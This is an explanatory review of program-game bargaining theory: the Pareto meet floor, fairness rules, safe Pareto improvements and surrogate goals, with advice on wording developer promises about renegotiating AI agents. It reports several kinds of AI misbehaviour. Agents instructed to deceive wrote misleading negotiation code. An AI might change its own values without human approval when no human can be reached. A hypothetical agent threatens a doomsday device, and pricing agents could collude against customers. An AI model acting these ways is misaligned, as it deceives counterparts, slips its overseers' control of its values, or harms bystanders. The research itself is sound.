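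How players would behave under disagreement thus determines how much cooperation they can sustain. They can punish a player without wasting any payoff by moving to a disagreement point that is worse for that player, which leads to a less favourable division. The other player benefits from this division and so has no reason to waive the punishment.

Miller and Watson's model is only partly comparable to program games. Its players always reach agreement in equilibrium, and actual disagreement would require adding something like overoptimism or private information. Players in a program game can clash because of mistaken beliefs, and they may meet only once. Still, the way Miller and Watson's players punish each other suggests that a better fallback would have to leave a player who raised their demand worse off without making the other player share the loss. A fallback of (1, 1) treats both players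 alike. To treat them differently, a program would have to identify who had raised their demand, which would require knowing what each player would have demanded without the floor.

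## Choosing what to add when the floor is not enough

In the Scheduling Game, the floor gives each player 1, although a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that their assumptions do not guarantee more than the floor in bargaining games, even if the programs renegotiate repeatedly. Players who want more must therefore add something, such as knowledge of each other's strategies, a shared standard of fairness, or joint promises made before they bargain.

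If the floor is not enough, a player may want a higher minimum that holds however the bargaining goes, or the players may only want something better than (1, 1) when their demands clash, which is much easier to get.

### Knowing the other side's strategy

The floor comes from research on cheap talk, which means non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. In *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, Rabin (1994) studied two players who know all the payoffs and talk before they act. He rejected the strong version of two common hypotheses, that talk leads players to a Nash equilibrium and that it leads them to an efficient one. His main positive result is that if the players are in equilibrium and talk for a long time, each gets at least as much as in the efficient Nash equilibrium that is worst for that player.

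Rabin used two solution concepts. In a negotiated equilibrium, each player knows the other's strategy exactly, except for the results of any randomisation. Negotiated rationalizability drops this requirement. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) explains that players still maximise their expected payoffs given their beliefs, and that Rabin restricts those beliefs in ways motivated by how people behave but does not require the two players' beliefs to be consistent with each other.

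DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that the first concept guarantees players the floor in bargaining problems, but the second, which is closer to subjective equilibrium, does not. The second still gives players some protection. Costa-Gomes (2002), in *A suggested interpretation of some experimental results on preplay communication*, notes that Rabin derived lower bounds on expected payoffs from such non-equilibrium notions too.

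To see why knowledge matters, suppose both players of the Scheduling Game insist on their favourite slot in every round of talks. In equilibrium, player 1 would know that player 2 never gives way, and would do better to concede and take 1. Without that knowledge, player 1 can keep believing that player 2 will concede in the next round. If player 2 believes the same about player 1, the talks end without an agreement.

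Rabin's bound uses only the Nash equilibria of the underlying game, so it can differ from the floor. In the Scheduling Game the two are equal, because slots 1 and 2 are both equilibria. In Macé and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so Rabin's bound is 1 for each player, while the floor is 0.

Whether the players speak simultaneously or in turn seems to matter little. In a dissertation on cheap talk, Santos (1991) replaced an earlier model's simultaneous announcements with sequential ones. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, Santos (2000) reaches results analogous to Rabin's for players who take turns.

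Without renegotiation, knowing the other player's strategy does not guarantee the floor, because a Nash equilibrium of a program game can give each player as little as they could secure alone. In the Scheduling Game, a player who randomises over the slots can secure only 3/7, so payoffs of (0.5, 0.5), which are below the floor, are possible in equilibrium.

### Why knowledge does not raise the minimum

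Even with known strategies and unlimited talk, Rabin's guarantee is only the payoff from the worst efficient equilibrium. It could hardly be higher, because the players may agree on slot 1 immediately, which leaves player 2 with a payoff of 1.

An earlier model by the economist Joseph Farrell shows that both players can end up near the floor at once. Removing slot 3 from the Scheduling Game leaves what economists call a Battle of the Sexes game. As Crawford describes the model, both players announce a slot in each round, and the first matching pair of announcements determines the slot they choose. If the talks end without a match, the players fall back on the symmetric equilibrium of the game without talk, in which each chooses their own favourite slot with probability ¾ and has an expected payoff of 0.75.

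Let v be what each player expects if the current round fails, and let h be the probability that a player announces their own favourite. Announcing it earns 3(1 − h) + hv, and conceding earns h + (1 − h)v. The two are equal when

h = (3 − v) / (4 − 2v).

With one round of talks, v is 0.75, so h is 0.9 and each player expects 0.975. With two rounds, each expects about 0.9997. Further rounds bring this closer to 1 but never above it, because players who are willing to concede cannot expect more than the payoff from conceding. Crawford reports Farrell's general conclusion that even unlimited rounds fall short of full efficiency. In this game, they give each player at most half of the 2 that each would expect from a coin toss.

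Letting only one player speak does raise that player's minimum. In another of Farrell's models, one player makes a single non-binding suggestion about what everyone should do. That player gets the highest payoff they could rationally hope for, provided some equilibrium offers it. If player 1 speaks, they would suggest slot 1 and get 3, while player 2 would get 1, which is still the floor. The players would first have to settle who makes the suggestion, and each would want the role. Crawford adds that games meeting Farrell's condition are very special, and that in other games talk may produce neither equilibrium nor efficiency.

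All of these results require players to take each other's words seriously. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, concede that it can always be rational to ignore talk, but they find it absurd to expect this of people who share a language and have no reason to lie. They cite experiments in which talk improved coordination in Battle of the Sexes, and more rounds of talk improved it further. *Let's talk it over* (2017) revisits the same models with level-k players, who reason only a limited number of steps about each other. It concludes that the players' "agreements" fall short of a full meeting of minds, and reaches very different conclusions about how well talk works.

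Rabin explored one way to do better in *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication*, which studies how negotiating over only a focal set of equilibria can enhance efficiency. Suppose both players of the Scheduling Game consider only lotteries that give slot 1 a probability between 40% and 60%. The worst of these for each player pays 1.8. If the logic of Rabin's main result carries over, the players' shared view of which deals deserve consideration raises the guaranteed payoff from 1 to 1.8.

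### Sharing a standard of fairness

The most demanding version of a shared view is a rule that picks a single outcome. Economists call such a rule a bargaining solution. It starts from a disagreement point, the payoffs the players get if they fail to agree, and divides the gains above it. Two of the best known are these:

- **The Nash solution** picks the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains.
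- **The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution** picks the efficient outcome that gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain that player could get.

Neither requires a common unit for the players' payoffs, because multiplying one player's payoffs by 10 does not change which outcome the rule picks.

In the original Scheduling Game, with the floor as the disagreement point, both solutions pick the coin toss. To make them pick different outcomes, suppose a fourth slot gives payoffs of (2.5, 2) if both assistants name it. Slots 1 and 2 are still efficient and the floor is still (1, 1). Each player can gain at most 2 over the floor.

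At slot 4 the gains are 1.5 and 1, with a product of 1.5, and no other outcome or lottery has a higher product. The Nash solution is therefore (2.5, 2). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of their largest possible gain, which is 2 for each. The best such outcome is a lottery in which they meet in slot 4 with probability 80% and in slot 2 otherwise. It pays (2.2, 2.2), so each player gets 60% of their largest gain.

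| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1 | 1 |
| Nash solution | 2.5 | 2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 2.2 | 2.2 |

If both players use the same solution, each gets at least twice the floor. But player 1 does better under the Nash solution, which gives (2.5, 2), and player 2 does better under the other, which gives (2.2, 2.2). Each can defend their preference as a principle of fairness. Suppose each player's program accepts only the outcome that player prefers. The agreement set is then empty and both get 0. If both also add their Pareto meet projections, they get (1, 1). Getting their preferred solution instead of the other would gain player 1 only 0.3 and player 2 only 0.2, but even with the floor, each gets at least 1 less than they would by giving in.

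Starting from the floor rather than the default has the advantage that neither player can gain by making failure worse for the other. Suppose a missed meeting gave player 2 a payoff of −2 instead of 0. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution measured from the default would shift to about (2.43, 2.05), which is better for player 1. Measured from the floor, it would stay at (2.2, 2.2), because the floor depends only on efficient outcomes.

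In 2022, a writer known as Diffractor proposed a bargaining solution of this kind, with the floor as its disagreement point. Macé and colleagues note that Diffractor does not address how the players would coordinate on that solution. Two players who prefer different rules would face the same problem as in the table.

### Bargaining with different ideas of fairness

Macé and colleagues also relate the floor to a 2013 proposal by AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong for agents that disagree about what is fair. The proposal includes a joint procedure that secures the floor for every player if they all use it.

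The caps described earlier illustrate such a procedure. Each player names the efficient outcome they consider fair, and accepts any outcome that gives the other player no more than the fair outcome would. In the example, player 1 considers (2.5, 2) fair and caps player 2 at 2. Player 2 considers (2.2, 2.2) fair and caps player 1 at 2.2. The best outcome within both caps is (2.2, 2), which gives player 1 0.3 less than they consider fair and player 2 0.2 less. This outcome is slightly inefficient, but far better for both players than (1, 1).

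How much this guarantees depends on what the other player might consider fair. If each player is sure to favour one of the two solutions above, player 1 gets at least 2.2 and player 2 at least 2. If a player might regard any efficient outcome as fair, including the one they like best, the guarantee is only the floor. A rough consensus about fairness can therefore raise the guarantee, even if the players never agree on a single rule.

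However, the consensus has to be sincere. Suppose player 1 pretends to consider slot 1 fair and caps player 2 at 1. Player 2's cap is still 2.2, so player 1 still gets 2.2, and player 2 drops from 2 to 1. Exaggerating doesn't lower player 1's payoff against a fixed cap, and can raise it if player 2's cap turns out to be generous. If both exaggerate, they are back at (1, 1). Macé and colleagues make the related point that Yudkowsky did not prove that each player would individually prefer to join the procedure.

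Player 2 could discourage exaggeration by lowering player 1's cap slightly as player 2's own payoff falls. For example, the cap could drop by a tenth of any shortfall in player 2's payoff below 2.2. Player 1 then gets 2.18 by capping player 2 at 2, but only 2.08 by capping player 2 at 1. But if both players sincerely consider their own favourite slot fair and both use sliding caps of this kind, they end up at about (0.78, 0.78), below the floor.

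### Promising a replacement before bargaining

The players may also be able to make a joint promise before they bargain. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the results safe Pareto improvements under improved coordination. In one form of the promise, summarised by Macé and colleagues, the players bargain as usual but randomise over efficient outcomes if their demands are incompatible.

In the Scheduling Game, the players could promise to toss a coin between slots 1 and 2 whenever their assistants name different slots or both name slot 3. Every inefficient result then becomes (2, 2), which is twice what the floor would give each player after a clash.

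The promise does not raise anyone's minimum, though. If the assistants both name slot 1, player 2 gets 1, and no safe improvement can change that, because slot 1 is efficient. In any game, a safe improvement must leave the payoffs of efficient results unchanged, so a player whose worst efficient outcome is a possible result of the bargaining cannot be sure of more than the floor.

The promise also removes a reason to concede. Suppose player 1 plans to demand slot 1 and thinks player 2 will give way with probability 80%, for an expected payoff of 2.4. Under the promise, player 2 gets 2 from a clash and only 1 from giving way, so player 2 has no reason to give way and player 1 can expect only 2. A confident player 1 would therefore refuse the promise. A replacement worth only (1, 1) would have left player 2 indifferent between clashing and giving way.

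Less confident players may gain from the larger replacement. In the earlier example with Hard and Soft programs, each player expected 1.5 in the symmetric equilibrium without a fallback and 1 with the floor. If a clash instead gives each player 2, both choose Hard and get that payoff. Compared with having no replacement, an equal one helps them if it gives each more than 1.5 and hurts them if it gives each between 1 and 1.5. But the players are then effectively no longer bargaining, and they must first agree on the replacement, which brings back the selection problem.

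### Promises whose breach others can detect

A joint promise helps only if the players keep it. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that anyone can check afterwards from how the players acted, so a contract or the threat of a damaged reputation can enforce them. By contrast, a promise to give a delegate different goals is hard to check without knowing how the delegate makes decisions.

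Their proofs mostly rely on the two assumptions behind the desert example, that players ignore strictly dominated actions (those that are worse than some other action whatever the other players do) and that they play games with the same structure the same way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add related assumptions for the case where only one player promises to act on their own default.

The simplest promise is **disarmament**, a commitment not to use certain actions. In one example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract, and each makes a high, medium or low demand. Alice, a lawyer, can hide loopholes in the contract. Bob can protect himself by insisting on a simple contract, but that makes the deal less flexible for both. By default, Alice hides loopholes and Bob insists on a simple contract. If Alice credibly commits not to hide loopholes, Bob no longer needs a simple contract, and each of them gets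 a payoff exactly 1 higher than before, whatever demands they make.

In a **token game**, the players only announce actions, having promised to carry out a particular outcome or lottery for each pair of announcements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of two countries that dispute a seaway. Each can claim the disputed part by diplomatic announcement or with its navy. Each could also claim the whole seaway, but by default this is a dominated choice because of the outrage it would cause. If both countries agreed to take turns claiming the whole seaway, however, they could share larger gains and use them to provide the token game's payoffs.

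| Claims to the disputed part | Default payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both by announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first country by navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second country by navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both by navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, which is never lower than v in this table. Because the same formula applies to every payoff, it does not change what either country wants to do. In the symmetric equilibrium, each country still sends its navy with probability 3/13, but its expected payoff rises from about 1.54 to about 2.92. This avoids the problem with the floor, which improves only the clash and so makes clashing more attractive.

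The third type is **default remapping**. A player who can credibly reveal how they would have acted by default promises to act as some function of that default. One player can do this alone. In an example that Sauerberg and Oesterheld take from Oesterheld and Conitzer, player 1 replaces each of two tempting actions with a more restrained one, player 2 responds in kind, and all four possible outcomes are better for both players. If all players can reveal their defaults, they can jointly promise a replacement for each default outcome. This achieves the same class of improvements as Oesterheld and Conitzer's improved coordination, using a weaker form of commitment.

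### When such promises exist, and how hard they are to find

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that with two players and lotteries, a token game that preserves the structure of the original cannot be an SPI if two or more of the possible default payoff profiles are already efficient. The players disagree about which of these efficient profiles is better. The Scheduling Game has two, (3, 1) and (1, 3).

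To preserve the structure, the token game must turn each of player 1's payoffs v into mv + b for some fixed m > 0 and b. Slots 1 and 2 are both efficient, so player 1's payoffs there must stay at 3 and 1. Only m = 1 and b = 0 satisfy both conditions, so player 1's payoff from a missed meeting is still 0. This argument doesn't apply to the seaway dispute because none of its default results is efficient once the countries can share the whole seaway.

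If no possible default result is efficient, a suitable token game always exists. If exactly one payoff profile is efficient, a token game exists when that profile gives each player either their highest or their lowest default payoff, and none exists when it does so for neither player. If it does so for only one player, a token game exists only if, in every result that pays that player a different amount than the efficient profile does, it is possible to raise that player's payoff without changing the other's.

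A token game can also work without preserving the structure if some available payoff profile is at least as good for everyone as every default result and better than at least one of those results. In the Scheduling Game, that profile would have to be (3, 3), which no lottery can produce.

Joint default remapping has no such restriction. An SPI exists whenever some outcome that survives the removal of dominated actions is inefficient, such as a missed meeting in the Scheduling Game.

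Sauerberg and Oesterheld also ask how hard it is for a computer to find these promises in a large payoff table. "Polynomial time" means the work grows moderately with the size of the table. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for NP-hard problems, which include the NP-complete ones. Researchers commonly believe that graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels, lies between these two levels of difficulty.

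| Promise | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Is a given promise an SPI? | Equivalent to graph isomorphism |
| Disarmament | Does any SPI exist? | NP-complete |
| Token game with lotteries | Does any SPI exist? | Polynomial time |
| Token game without lotteries | Does any SPI exist? | Polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
| Default remapping by one player | Does any SPI exist? | NP-hard |
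| Default remapping by all players | Does any SPI exist? | Polynomial time |

None of these theorems gives a minimum payoff comparable to the floor. They establish whether some improvement exists, and the proof for token games may change each result only slightly. For token games with lotteries, Sauerberg and Oesterheld have an efficient method for optimising a weighted sum of the players' expected payoffs. The method does not generally cover maximising one player's gain subject to a minimum for the other, which is closer to what a floor requires.

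In their examples, payoffs can fall below the floor or stay above it. Over all outcomes in the contract game, the floor is 3 for Alice and 1 for Bob. After Alice gives up loopholes, excessive demands still leave each of them with 2, so Alice can end up below her floor. In the seaway dispute, a country that alone claims the whole seaway gets −10 and its rival gets 10. That outcome is efficient, so the floor is −10 for each country. The token game's worst result, −4, is considerably better. It can exceed the floor because neither country would claim the whole seaway by default.

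With joint default remapping, if the players replace every inefficient result with an efficient one, each of them gets at least the floor by definition. The table compares the additions, with figures from the Scheduling Game unless otherwise stated.

| Added assumption | Resulting guarantee | What fails if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| The players know each other's strategies and talk for a long time | Each gets at least the payoff of their worst efficient Nash equilibrium, here 1 | Each waits for the other to concede, and both can fall below the floor |
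| Only one player makes a suggestion, and both take it seriously | 3 for the player who speaks and 1 for the other | Both claim the role, or the listener ignores the suggestion, and they can miss the meeting |
| Both use the same bargaining solution | With the fourth slot, (2.5, 2) or (2.2, 2.2), depending on the solution | Their demands clash, and they get the floor if both have added it, otherwise 0 |
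| Both set caps, and their ideas of fairness lie within a known range | Each gets at least their worst payoff in that range: with the fourth slot, 2.2 and 2 if the range is the two solutions | An extreme or exaggerated view can push the other player down to the floor |
| Both can promise to replace every inefficient result, and they agree on the replacement | An efficient outcome, such as (2, 2) after a clash, but still only 1 for a player who concedes | Without an agreed replacement the default stands; if the promise changes their demands, a player can lose compared with having no promise |
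| The players can enforce a disarmament or token-game promise, and they play games of the same structure alike | No result is worse than its default, but there is no general minimum, and token games cannot help in the Scheduling Game | A player who would have given way may now insist, which can leave both worse off than the default |

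## Wording a promise about an AI system that renegotiates

A developer who promises that "our AI agents will avoid the worst bargaining failures" makes two claims. The first is that if every party runs a suitable renegotiation program, nobody ends up below the floor. An auditor can check this by reading code and calculating. The second is that the other parties will choose to run such programs and will not respond to this agent's willingness to renegotiate by bargaining harder. This second claim depends on the beliefs and responses of people the developer may never meet, and it rests on the disputed non-punishment assumption.

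### The conditions as a checklist

| Condition | How to check it | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Others can read the program | Ask an outside team to confirm that the published code matches the running code | Two renegotiating programs do not recognise each other and play their defaults |
| Others can verify what it would have done against other programs | Run it against pairs of test programs that differ only in whether they offer a fallback | It bargains harder against the program that offers one |
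| The parties commit independently | Collect the programs under seal and open them together | Demands vary with the order of submission or with earlier announcements |
| Everyone knows the payoffs | Have each side compute the floor separately | The two floors differ, and the fallbacks do not overlap |
| The agents maximise expected utility | Give each agent many choices between outcomes and lotteries | Its choices contradict each other or its recorded payoffs |
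| Every party uses such a program | Run a trial in which the default programs clash | Some program plays its default although a fallback exists |

The programs must also share a transitive selection function and compute their fallbacks from the same outcome. With three or more parties, each must have at least one improvement to add. An auditor can determine by calculation whether these conditions hold.

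DiGiovanni and colleagues leave to future work what happens if players cannot read each other's code precisely, cannot check whether a program follows a template, or do not take part at all.

### Code that others can read and test

An AI agent is often a neural network, and nobody can read a negotiating strategy off its weights. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) contrasts these weights with submitted code, which people can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify. A developer can therefore have a language model write a short program that makes the commitment. The promise covers only that program, so the auditor must also check that the model cannot override the program later.

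*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing commitment strategies or source code may be impractical and may lead to incompatible implementations. Unconditional commitments don't require disclosure, and they can help by ruling out a threat. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no unconditional commitment by one player leads to mutual cooperation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token games also avoid the disclosure problem, because the parties can play them in person, but they do not guarantee the Pareto meet minimum.

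A party also needs to know how the other side's program would have responded to different commitments, not only what it does now. DiGiovanni points out that agents in the published framework can verify this about each other precisely. Without that ability, a party that offers a fallback may worry that the other side is demanding more because of that fallback.

The paired tests in the checklist address this worry for a fixed program. They are not enough for a model that writes a new program for each negotiation, because it might have written a different program if it had expected no fallback. The auditor therefore has to rerun the model without the expectation of a fallback and compare the demands in the two runs.

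### Surrogate goals

DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might make these comparisons unnecessary. A developer would give the AI a surrogate goal and delegate all the bargaining to it. Counterparts would then verify the change of goal instead of working out what the AI would have demanded in other circumstances. Whether this works is still a research question.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 post. In that post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice changes her goals so that she dreads the creation of a certain sphere, which Bob can threaten to create.

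An example shows how this helps. Suppose Bob demands 20 from Alice and threatens to do her 100 worth of harm, though he would lose 10 by doing so. Alice's AI has a 60% chance of giving in, and Bob carries out the threat if it refuses. On average, Alice loses 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 52, and Bob gains 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8.

Alice now makes her AI care about preventing the sphere. Creating it would lower Bob's payoff by 9 and do no harm by Alice's original goals. If the AI still gives in 60% of the time, Alice loses only 12 on average and Bob gains 8.4. Bob therefore prefers to threaten to create the sphere, and both are better off.

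The AI must give in to sphere threats about as often as it gave in to the original threats. If Bob expects it to give in to sphere threats less than about 59% of the time, he does better by making the original threat. If it gives in 90% of the time, Alice's average loss rises from 12 to 18, and Bob has more reason to make threats.

DiGiovanni calls the required property concession equivalence. Suppose a threat against the original goal would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out as a surrogate threat. If the two threats are equally credible, the AI must be equally likely to concede to either. In the example, α is 10/9. A higher ratio compensates a threatener who doubts that the AI will respond to both threats in the same way. If the sphere cost Bob only 5, α would be 2, and he would prefer to threaten the sphere if he expected the AI to concede more than 52% of the time.

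An agent can have this property without caring about the sphere, by following a policy of conceding equally often. But a counterpart would then have to verify a policy, which again raises the question of how the agent would respond to threats nobody has made.

Even a perfect surrogate goal does not stop extortion. Alice still gives up resources when her AI concedes, and Baumann notes that a malicious agent may become more powerful by collecting them. The goal also does not guarantee both parties their floor. Bob's floor is 0, which he could get by dropping his demand, but he gets −9 if he has to create the sphere.

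Others may also have difficulty verifying the goal if they cannot see how the AI makes decisions. A developer might also block the option by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule that forbids an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had wiped out humanity, nobody could give that approval. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach a human.

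### Commitments made one after another

Sealed submission prevents either party from waiting to see the other's program, but it does not guarantee that their choices are independent if both agents run on the same language model. Each agent might then treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. The incentive argument requires agents to consider this evidence negligible or ignore it when deciding.

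For parties that commit in sequence, the only support so far is unpublished, and DiGiovanni still wants to study two complications. An agent may announce its commitment early to influence the others. More speculatively, advanced AIs may respond both to a commitment and to the beliefs and decision theory behind it. DiGiovanni and colleagues add that a first mover's decision to renegotiate could signal private information to the second mover.

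*Boomerang*, a forum post about races to commit first, describes a protocol with a mandatory delay before commitments bind. When the delay ends, each participant confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that decision depend on what others have decided. The proposal is meant to prevent some, but not all, miscoordination. Until someone publishes a proof for the sequential case, a developer should limit the promise to simultaneous submissions.

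### Payoffs that the parties do not fully know

A small error in a program's recorded payoffs can eliminate the fallback. Suppose the default programs clash in the Scheduling Game, and each program accepts only the outcomes in its own Pareto meet projection. Player 1's program records slot 1 as worth 0.8 to player 2, when it is actually worth 1. It therefore sets player 2's floor at 0.8 and accepts only lotteries that, under its recorded payoffs, are worth exactly 0.8 to player 2.

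Player 2's program accepts only lotteries that pay player 1 exactly 1 and player 2 at least 1. No lottery meets both sets of conditions, so both players get 0. If player 1's program had recorded 1.2, some lottery would have met both, and player 2 would have received slightly more than 1. An auditor should therefore look first for errors that understate what concessions are worth to the other side.

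Private information is harder to deal with, because a party may have good reasons to hide it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 proposes a division of a territory, and country 2 either accepts it or fights. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that a strong country 2 rejects, and they go to war.

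Country 2 could let inspectors assess its army, but they would also discover which of two locations is its weak point. Without that information, country 1 does not risk a sneak attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. With the inspectors' report, it could attack without guessing. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead even though full disclosure was possible.

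DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with commitment devices that decide both how to act and whether to reveal information, depending on the other side's device. Country 2 can then admit the inspectors only if country 1 has committed itself to the agreed settlement. If a player submits some other device, the remaining players share their information only with each other and punish that player.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support every efficient outcome in equilibrium, as long as each player expects at least what they would get if the others punished them as hard as possible without revealing their own information. Computer programs can approximate these devices, so that no player expects to gain more than a small amount by switching programs.

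This does not extend the floor guarantee to private information, because in DiGiovanni and Clifton's equilibria the players share a common prior and correctly anticipate each other's devices. The floor is meant to hold even when players' expectations are wrong. DiGiovanni and colleagues think the same ideas should make SPIs possible when payoffs are private, but leave constructing them to later work.

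### How the agents decide, and who takes part

The expected utility requirement can probably be loosened. The incentive proof compares a program with its extension against one counterpart at a time and shows that the extension is never worse. Any agent willing to make a change that cannot hurt it could accept this argument, even without exact probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original SPIs also did not need probabilities, although they did not guarantee the floor.

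The agent's payoffs must still value lotteries correctly, because many fallbacks are lotteries. If the agent dislikes gambles more than its recorded payoffs imply, its program may count a lottery as an improvement when the agent would prefer the default.

The requirement that every party participate is harder to relax. One party can adopt a surrogate goal alone, but DiGiovanni and colleagues say it is an open question what one-sided SPIs would look like in program games. A developer can verify only its own agents and those of cooperating partners, so the promise should name the parties it covers.

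### What language models have done so far

DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that current AI systems lacked the extreme transparency and commitment abilities in their model. Researchers have since tested some of what that model requires. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first measured how well language models understand strategic code, using their benchmark SPARC, which contains 239 programs for playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The language model reads each program and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

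The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the class names. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy was 84%. Step-by-step reasoning helped weaker models a great deal. For example, it raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40% to 80%. The models made more mistakes with programs that randomise, which is a concern for renegotiation that relies on lotteries.

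Newer models may well do better, but the theorem assumes no errors. Algorithm 2 avoids part of the problem because it runs the other program's code instead of having a model interpret it, but the people or models that write and audit the programs still have to understand them.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid and can take the other player's coins at that player's expense. Each of the ten runs had ten stages, and at each stage both agents wrote a new Python program after seeing the other's previous one. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

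The agents reacted to each other. From the second stage on, another language model classified only 9.9% of new programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. But the programs read the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, as the agents came to rely on the history of play. The only agents that regularly wrote code that seemed mainly intended to mislead were those instructed to deceive, and they did not substantially outperform their opponents.

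Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. Plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both a cooperative and a deceptive population were stable. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites the mixture of cooperative and deceptive behaviour as a reason for practical safeguards when commitments rely on inspecting programs.

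None of these programs had a renegotiation step. The Prisoner's Dilemma would also be a poor test of the floor, because the floor in that game is lower than the payoff from mutual defection.

Researchers have also begun to implement surrogate goals in language-model agents. They try to make an agent respond to a threat to burn money as it would to a threat to spend the same amount on hurting the person it represents. This work does not address whether two renegotiating programs reach the floor.

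The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for such a commitment. It also wants to know whether models suggest an SPI where one is clearly advisable, answer factual questions about SPIs correctly, and gather relevant information before committing. It plans to start with chat conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then to simulated environments such as Welfare Diplomacy.

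DiGiovanni's agenda links to one preliminary example but reports no failure rates. Anecdotally, the researchers found that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of context. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may occur in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and is unsure how well findings about current models will apply to later ones.

Neither the experiments nor the planned tests measure the floor. A direct test would need a bargaining game in which the floor is better than a clash, such as the Scheduling Game. Researchers would have the same agents play with and without the fallback and record how often a clash leaves someone below the floor. They would also need to record how often the agents clash, because the fallback may encourage harder demands. If 300 independent clashes all ended at or above the floor, researchers could conclude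 with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of clashes would leave someone below it, but only against counterparts like those in the test.

### Four sample promises

**"No outcome worse than full concession."** The theory supports this for two parties, as a claim about the mechanism. Both programs must use the same format, payoff record and selection function, compute their fallbacks from the same outcome, and not narrow what they accept because of the fallback. With three or more parties, "full concession" should become "the party's worst efficient outcome", since that can be worse than conceding to any one of the others. A supportable wording for two parties is:

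> "If both parties' programs pass the published checks, neither party will get less than it would by conceding everything to the other, measured by the payoffs on record."

**"Efficient outcomes."** The theory does not support this except where the floor is itself efficient, as in games of pure common interest. Two programs that meet at (1, 1) in the Scheduling Game have kept the promise about full concession, but not this one. Stronger guarantees require further assumptions, such as a shared standard of fairness. The developer can say:

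> "If negotiations fail and all parties' programs accept a fallback, the fallback will leave no party worse off than the failure would have, though better deals may still exist."

**"Fair outcomes."** Renegotiation is useful partly because the parties do not have to agree on what is fair. It therefore preserves whatever advantage one side already had. DiGiovanni describes two AI agents that are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50% whatever happens. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiating programs keep these demands but replace the doomsday device with an ordinary struggle for control. Both agents prefer this to doomsday, but it does nothing to make the division fair. A more accurate promise is:

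> "Our renegotiation step does not change the demands in either party's default program, and it does not make the outcome fair."

The word "default" matters here, because a party may have written a more demanding default program in anticipation of the fallback.

**"Safe against any counterpart."** This is false. A counterpart can refuse to renegotiate, or treat an agent worse because it does. Tests can support a narrower statement:

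> "Our agent follows its default program against programs outside the published format. We publish a list of the programs we tested it against and identify any that treated it worse because it renegotiates."

### Whose payoffs count

All four wordings concern only the parties to the negotiation. Suppose that any meeting in the Scheduling Game reduces a bystander's payoff by 5. After a clash, renegotiation moves the two players from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the bystander loses 5. The programs classify this as an improvement because the payoff table omits the bystander's payoff.

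If we add the bystander as a third player, cancelling the meeting gives payoffs of (0, 0, 0) and becomes efficient, because any meeting would hurt the bystander. The first two players' floors drop from 1 to 0. The rule that renegotiation may not leave any party worse off than the default now protects the bystander by keeping the meeting cancelled. The bystander's floor is −5, which would not protect them.

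In a real negotiation, two companies' pricing agents might likewise avoid a price war by settling on higher prices, at their customers' expense. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest experiments with more than two agents, partly to study collusion, such as two agents joining forces against a third. A developer should therefore state whose payoffs the programs include and who else the outcome may affect.

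The guarantee protects the parties only to the extent that their recorded payoffs are correct. If an agent's recorded payoff for a meeting in slot 3 is 1 but its owner would actually lose 2 by attending, renegotiating from a missed meeting to slot 3 leaves the owner worse off. This can happen even if both programs pass every test of their code, so the owner has to check the payoffs before the agent commits.
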